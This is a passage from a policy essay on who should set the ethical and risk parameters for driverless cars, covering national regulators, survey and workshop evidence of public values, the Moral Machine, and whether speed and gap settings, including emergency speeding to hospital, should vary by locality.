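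Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which reported in 2017, accepted driverless cars only if they promised less harm than human drivers cause, which it called a positive balance of risks. This test again applies to the technology as a whole, but the commission also set a limit on individual decisions. It wanted to ban decisions based on personal features such as age, gender or physical constitution, as the University of York pointed out in its response to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission. The ban was meant for unavoidable accidents, where a car might otherwise choose its victim, and should not be read as a ban on noticing that a passenger is ill.

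In the United States, developers largely judge for themselves when a car is ready, although states can add conditions, as Texas has. Regulators can still intervene afterwards, sometimes over a single manoeuvre. Tesla, for example, chose a setting that allowed rolling stops, then changed it in a recall after meeting the regulator. Intervening afterwards works best for behaviour that is common and easy to see. A regulator would probably not notice a car that keeps to 40 mph while its passenger dies, because the car breaks no traffic rule.

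### Limits for advanced AI

People who work on the safety of general-purpose AI have a similar argument about who should set the limits, with much larger harms in mind. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two kinds of limit. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a new model may add to the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. A capability threshold specifies something the model must not be able to do unless the company adds safeguards.

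Choosing between risk thresholds and capability thresholds for AI is like choosing between a limit on the probability of a crash, which is closer to what people care about, and a speed limit, which is easier to check. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on directly. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators should define the risk thresholds in the long run.

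Many experts seem to agree that companies should not set the acceptable level of risk alone. In a survey of experts about thresholds for advanced AI, between 51% and 78% wanted third parties to set them. The public may not share this view, and a third party could be anything from an elected government to a standards committee made up of engineers from the same companies.

A proposal from 2026 separates the political choice from the technical one more sharply. The public, through its institutions, would set a permitted failure rate, and engineers would then certify that a system stays below it. Suppose Parliament decided that a robotaxi could miss at most one heart attack in 100. If a system recognised the heart attack in all 300 representative test cases, engineers could be 95% confident that it met the standard. They would not need to judge whether one in 100 was the right figure.

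Much of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as "representative". The earlier experiment on a severe asthma attack showed that changing the answer format can reverse a model's recommendation, so an engineer who chose the format would almost be choosing the result. Somebody also has to define failure. If a car recognises the heart attack, calls ahead and drives to hospital at 40 mph, an engineer could record a success, but the passenger's family might disagree.

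### The developers' case

Developers have two good reasons to want limited involvement from regulators. They know their systems best, and detailed rules take time. In an earlier consultation response, techUK said that manufacturers would define how their systems could safely handle the conditions they were designed for and provide evidence of this. It opposed additional requirements at that stage of approval. In another response, it wanted the safety principles to be a framework that the public could understand rather than a technical tool for checking compliance.

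The department's second document, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises the 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence. Delay was a common worry. Several respondents thought that a standard above "careful and competent" would mean longer checks, higher costs and fewer companies in the market. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them also means more road deaths. One respondent added that a higher standard might make the cars so cautious that other drivers found them a nuisance.

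Others thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard. They argued it would mean accepting the current number of deaths on British roads, and that machines that never get tired or distracted ought to do better than people. The department agreed with the first group. It described the standard as a balance between safety and early deployment, and pointed out that average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It also cited Waymo's finding of 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles, while noting that the finding came from one company in another country.

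If British robotaxis were as safe as Waymo's, a long delay over the general standard would be hard to justify. But the risk of delay is a weak argument against ministers deciding about medical emergencies, because cars could start work keeping to the speed limit, with almost all of the safety benefit, while Parliament considered an exception. A better objection is that there should be a common international standard, since manufacturers would not want different emergency software for every country. However, they already have to deal with speed limits that differ between countries.

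Developers' expertise also covers only part of the problem. A developer knows far better than a minister how quickly its car can stop from 60 mph and how often it fails to detect a cyclist, but these facts don't determine how much danger the cyclist should face to save the passenger three minutes. Wayve and FiveAI more or less acknowledged this when they asked the government to settle questions of value. A minister could decide whether a car may exceed the speed limit in a life-threatening emergency, by how much and on what kinds of road, without designing any of the software. The developer would then have to prove that its car could recognise the emergency and keep to those conditions, or leave the exception out.

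## How can local values enter?

If Parliament let driverless cars exceed the speed limit in a life-threatening emergency, it would still have to decide whether one set of limits suits the whole country. People in a city centre may worry most about pedestrians, while people in a remote village may worry more about how long an ambulance takes to arrive.

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, proposed that governments give automated cars an **ethical goal function**, a mathematical statement of what a community expects from them, which could vary from place to place. Like the British law commissions, Reed and colleagues argue that nobody can write a rule for every situation. They add that a car trained on examples of driving does not learn the values behind them, so somebody has to write those values down. They think elected politicians should do this, not car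 makers.

### Adding up a community's preferences

The idea comes from research on AI safety. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, give a formula for combining many people's preferences. In slightly simplified notation, it is

U(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ fₙᵢ(Cᵢ).

Here s is the situation before the car acts, a is the action and s′ is the result. Each Cᵢ is something measurable, such as the danger to people outside the car. Each person n chooses a curve f, which turns that measurement into a score, and a weight w for how much that score matters to them. A person's weights add up to 1, so everyone has one vote, which they can split among the measurements. Σ adds up the weighted scores, and the car takes the action with the highest total.

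Because the formula covers the action as well as the result, people can give weight to how a death came about. Someone who thinks killing a cyclist is worse than failing to save a passenger can include that view, which a simple count of deaths would leave out. Aliman and Kester stress that people can disagree on the weights as long as they agree on what to measure, how to combine the votes, and how to check afterwards whether the function is working.

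Agreeing on how to combine the votes may be hard. At the junction with the motorcyclist, pulling out carried 9.45 points of risk and waiting carried 20 seconds of delay. In a hypothetical vote of ten residents, with a point and a second counting equally before weighting, six put 80% of their vote on risk and 20% on delay, so they would want the car to wait. The other four put 30% on risk and 70% on delay, so they would want it to go. Adding up all ten residents' weighted penalties gives 56.7 for pulling out and 80 for waiting, so the car would pull out, whereas a majority vote would make it wait.

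Under the 2021 proposal, an international body would design the framework and each country's transport ministry would set the values. Cars would switch functions when they crossed a border. Ministers would test the values in simulations, consult the public and revise them as crashes and opinions changed. Manufacturers could still offer sportier or more comfortable driving within the function, but passengers could not alter it. Reed and colleagues reject the ethical knob because a passenger who chose the selfish setting might cause a pedestrian's death.

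Their car would choose the speed that scored highest, given the risk of a collision, the road, the weather and other road users. They don't mention the passenger's health as a factor, but a community could add it.

### What British people said

Two years later, Reed, Houghton and colleagues tried to find out what a British community would put into such a function (*Self-driving but guided by people*, 2023). In late 2022 they surveyed people about an imaginary self-driving bus that carried up to 12 passengers around a city at no more than 25 mph. They recruited mostly through Facebook and received 1,502 usable responses. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated how much they agreed with each of 30 statements.

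| What the bus should do | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Take more risks, such as using a smaller gap, to make up time | 3.39 |
| Put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision, even at others' expense | 5.23 |
| Take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even if it risks injuring passengers | 6.96 |
| Break a road rule to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| Not break a road rule to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |

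Most respondents seem to have accepted rule-breaking to prevent harm but not to save time. That distinction is harder to apply when a passenger has a heart attack, because the car would prevent harm by saving time. None of the 30 statements mentioned a sick passenger.

The researchers then held two workshops in London with 15 people in total. In one exercise, a bus on its way to the theatre was stuck at a busy junction and edged out into oncoming traffic to stay on time. Some participants pointed out that a bus that never edged out would never leave. But both groups disliked taking risks to keep to a schedule, and the researchers made this one of their "ethical red lines". They acknowledged that people might feel differently about another kind of trip. The exercise is certainly a poor guide to how much risk people would accept to reach a hospital on time.

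In the second workshop, facilitators asked seven participants whether the bus should move into a crossing on a red light to let an ambulance pass. Most wanted it to obey the light, while survey respondents had tended to favour breaking the rule. One participant said the answer depended on the risk to people in the ambulance compared with the risk to people on the bus. This is close to the earlier test for speeding, which compares the added danger, Δp, with the expected benefit to the patient, q × Δs.

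Local variation also had some support. One participant expected a London bus to take more risks than one in the countryside, because London drivers have to be aggressive. Another wanted the bus to edge out until somebody stopped, as they would themselves. But Reed and colleagues concluded that opinions on many topics were too diverse for people to agree on a mathematical description.

The government's more recent study covered more places. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a Norfolk village. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in each place to discuss what "careful and competent" driving means.

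The session plan includes an exercise called "travelling to the hospital", but the published report does not include the question, the answers or the annex with the workshop materials. The trip could have been an emergency, like that of the woman with chest pain, or a routine appointment, so the exercise cannot support either side of the argument about speeding.

The rest of the study does show that expectations differ by place. Rural participants talked about speed, poor visibility, farm machinery and reversing on single-track lanes, while urban participants talked more about pedestrians. Opinion also differed within places. Most drivers in all three places thought most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. A function for Leicester that averaged these views might satisfy neither group. Even a single group's views could be hard to interpret.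 Rural non-drivers wanted cars to follow the Highway Code without deviation, but also to stick to the law "unless avoiding an accident".

Participants were much clearer about who should set the benchmark. They wanted the government to do it, and nobody suggested leaving it to private companies. When asked what evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of 84 people chose independent certification or audits.

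The bodies that participants said they trusted were national, so this is not quite an argument for local control. Trust in local government may also vary. In 2019, more than 2,500 people in 24 cities took part in day-long discussions about driverless vehicles. Chng's *What do Singaporeans want from Driverless Mobility?* compares five of the cities. Participants there trusted government more than transport companies, non-profit organisations or insurers, but trust in local government differed from city to city.

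### Do values differ between countries?

The best-known international evidence comes from the Moral Machine, a website where people chose which of two groups a driverless car should kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* summarises nine preferences they found worldwide. The strongest were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was among the weakest.

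The strength of these preferences varied between three groups of countries: a Western group covering most of North America, Europe and the Commonwealth, a mainly Asian Eastern group, and a Southern group that included most of Central and South America. People in the Western group were much more likely than people in the other two to strongly prefer saving the greater number.

Later studies also found differences of degree. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The broad pattern was the same in every country, but its strength varied considerably. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* compared Britain with Japan and found a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians in Japan. This might reflect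 communitarian values, lower car ownership or recent news about crashes involving elderly drivers. If it was the news, a government that regularly revised its function might just be responding to recent news coverage.

Critics object that the Moral Machine narrowed the debate to dilemmas that hardly ever happen. As in other trolley problems, the outcome of each choice is also known in advance. A person's preference for killing one pedestrian over two passengers therefore doesn't show how much risk to a cyclist they would accept to improve a patient's chances.

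*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people wanted an autonomous car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this gave the best outcome. More drivers also favoured swerving when the odds were unknown than when they were known.

A person's answer may also depend on whether they imagine themselves in the car or in front of it. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* describes seven studies, modelled on the Moral Machine, that examined how perspective and the way people made the decision influenced their choices. The studies included more than 12,000 decisions by people in the United States and Denmark. If perspective changes the answer, somebody has to choose whether to ask residents to answer as passengers or as cyclists.

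The size of the Moral Machine's dataset doesn't solve these problems, and much of the data is incomplete. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reports that a study that needed answers to all 13 dilemmas could use data from only 51,122 of 1.3 million respondents.

A government should not adopt every preference that a survey finds. Moral Machine users tended to spare people of high social status over those of low status, and people of a healthy weight over overweight people. A car that drove closer to a homeless person than to an executive would be acting on the first of these preferences. Germany's ethics commission wanted to ban decisions based on personal features, and such a ban is useful only if a local majority cannot repeal it.

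### From an opinion to a setting

A council that knew what its residents wanted would still need to convert their answers, such as an average agreement of 3.39 with taking more risk, into quantities such as a gap in seconds or a probability of a crash.

Reed and colleagues partly did this by linking their statements to eight factors, such as trust, legality and the safety of others. They gave each statement a weight of +1 if agreeing with it counted for a factor and −1 if it counted against, then multiplied each answer by its weight and averaged the results. Trust ranked first and legality near the bottom, although workshop members who ranked the eight factors directly put legality third. The scoring may explain part of this, because the ranking partly depends on how the researchers worded the statements. Someone who answered 5 to everything would score +5 on a factor with only positive weights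 and −5 on one with only negative weights.

They suggest a better method for future studies, in which people watch a simulated car pull out into traffic. If one person thinks the gap is safe, the next person sees a smaller one. If the gap also grew whenever somebody objected, the process would settle near a gap that half of the residents accept and half think is too small. A council could instead choose a gap that 90% accept, but the cars would wait longer.

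Small differences in the chosen gap can have large effects on risk. If one town chooses a minimum gap of seven seconds, the chance of hitting the motorcyclist in the smallest permitted gap is one in 740, as before, but if the next town chooses six and a half seconds, the chance is about one in 160, more than four times as high. Few people watching a screen would notice that the half-second difference had raised the risk that much.

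*Goodness behind a wheel* mentions that some researchers favour a "hybrid" approach, which combines ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement. At the junction, residents could say what chance of a collision they would accept to avoid a long wait, and engineers could work out the gap in traffic that this requires.

The drive to hospital needs a different number. Let k be the number of patients' deaths that residents consider as bad as one death caused by a speeding car. The earlier test then becomes

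k × Δp < q × Δs.

Setting k = 1 gives the original condition. Residents would choose k, while engineers and doctors would estimate the rest. On the earlier figures, speeding for a suspected heart attack passes the test unless k is above about 1,000, but speeding for a broken arm fails once k is above 1.4. A community that cared twice as much about cyclists as its neighbour might therefore decide differently about broken arms, but hardly ever about heart attacks.

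Local facts matter much more, because Δs depends on how quickly an ambulance can arrive. A national formula with a single k could therefore produce different speeds in a city and a remote village without anyone asking about local values.

Some people will not choose any value of k. A participant in a London workshop called the rules of the road "sacred almost", which suggests that no number of patients would justify speeding. Aliman and Kester allow governments to add legal rules to the function as constraints. If the speed limit is one of these constraints, the car will never exceed it, and the residents' weights can affect only how it drives within the limit.

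Engineers have begun developing methods for recording such choices. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a template that classifies a system's goals as social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural, so that designers can trace each requirement back to a value. Switching between stored settings at a border should be fairly simple. Responding to values that change while a system is running is harder. According to *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), methods for handling the resulting trade-offs are largely unexplored.

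### Who counts as local?

Small groups are a weak basis for any of these numbers. Only 11 non-drivers attended the rural workshop in the 2026 study. If rural non-drivers were evenly divided on a question, a random group of 11 would split eight to three or more unevenly over a fifth of the time. A council would need about 385 randomly chosen residents to estimate a percentage to within five points.

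Workshops are instead meant to let people learn and change their minds. In an earlier British project, Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, over 150 people in five places each attended three workshops in late 2018. The discussion was serious, but it involved only about 30 people per place.

Discussion can change people's answers a great deal. Before the 2026 workshops, 33 of 87 people thought that "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars. Afterwards, 61 of 84 did. The Department for Transport study attributes much of the support to a graph that placed the standard well above average driving. Informed opinions are probably a better basis for policy than first impressions, but using them gives whoever draws the graph some influence over the level of risk that is set.

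Many people who use a road do not live nearby. Norfolk has a large tourist trade, but the workshops there concentrated on full-time residents. A visiting cyclist would face a risk that residents had chosen, and a visiting heart patient might not know that the car would not speed up in an emergency. Residents can also outvote a minority who bear more of the danger. In Leicester, a third of households have no car. Drivers in such a city might accept smaller gaps to save time, while pedestrians from households without cars faced more of the risk.

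A boundary can also create inequality between people on the same road. Suppose half of the six-mile road to the hospital is in a county that allows 60 mph in an emergency, and half is in one that does not. The woman would save a minute and a half instead of three minutes. Cyclists in the first county would face more danger than those in the second, but the difference would be tiny, so the inequality would fall mainly on patients. If cars sped on one trip in 200,000, and speeding made those trips 3.4 times as dangerous, the cyclists' total risk would rise by about 0.001%.

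In everyday driving, the risk would fall mainly on other road users. Choosing a gap of seven seconds or six and a half affects ordinary trips, and a motorcyclist cannot know which number applies.

### Local choices within a national minimum

Whether it is right for cars to behave differently in different places depends partly on an old dispute in ethics. *The Relativistic Car* explains that if two societies disagree about whether an act is right, a relativist can hold that it is right for one and wrong for the other, while a universalist holds that it must be right for both or wrong for both.

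A universalist can still accept different speeds where the facts differ, such as when one village is much further from an ambulance than another. A local vote can be a fair way to settle a close question, such as whether to speed for a broken arm. It is a much worse way to decide whether to speed to save a heart patient three minutes when the estimates favour speeding by 1,000 to one.

People in the London workshops wanted a common minimum for a different reason. When facilitators asked whether they would accept lower safety standards for a cheaper ride, everybody said no, and one participant feared that poorer passengers would get a less safe service. A similar objection applies to letting safety depend on where a passenger lives.

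A national minimum usually lets local authorities be stricter but not laxer. That works for gaps at junctions, as long as the cars can still pull out. In an emergency, it isn't clear which direction is stricter, because keeping to 40 mph protects the cyclist but endangers the patient. A national minimum would therefore need both a cap on the danger to people outside the car and a guaranteed level of help for the person inside. It should also rule out weights based on social status, sex or body size. The emergency exception should probably be national too, because patients cross boundaries and few places could collect enough evidence to justify their own version.

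Councils would still have plenty to decide, and speed limits are already a good tool for doing so. A local limit reflects local conditions, the council can change it, and residents can complain to somebody they elected. It also appears on a sign, so visitors can see it, unlike a weight hidden in a car's software. Councils could also mark roads where a car must never exceed the limit, such as the street outside a school. This would fit well with the tenth of the draft British principles, on taking account of place. Residents could point out a blind bend or a popular crossing place without having to decide how to weigh cyclists' lives against patients' lives.
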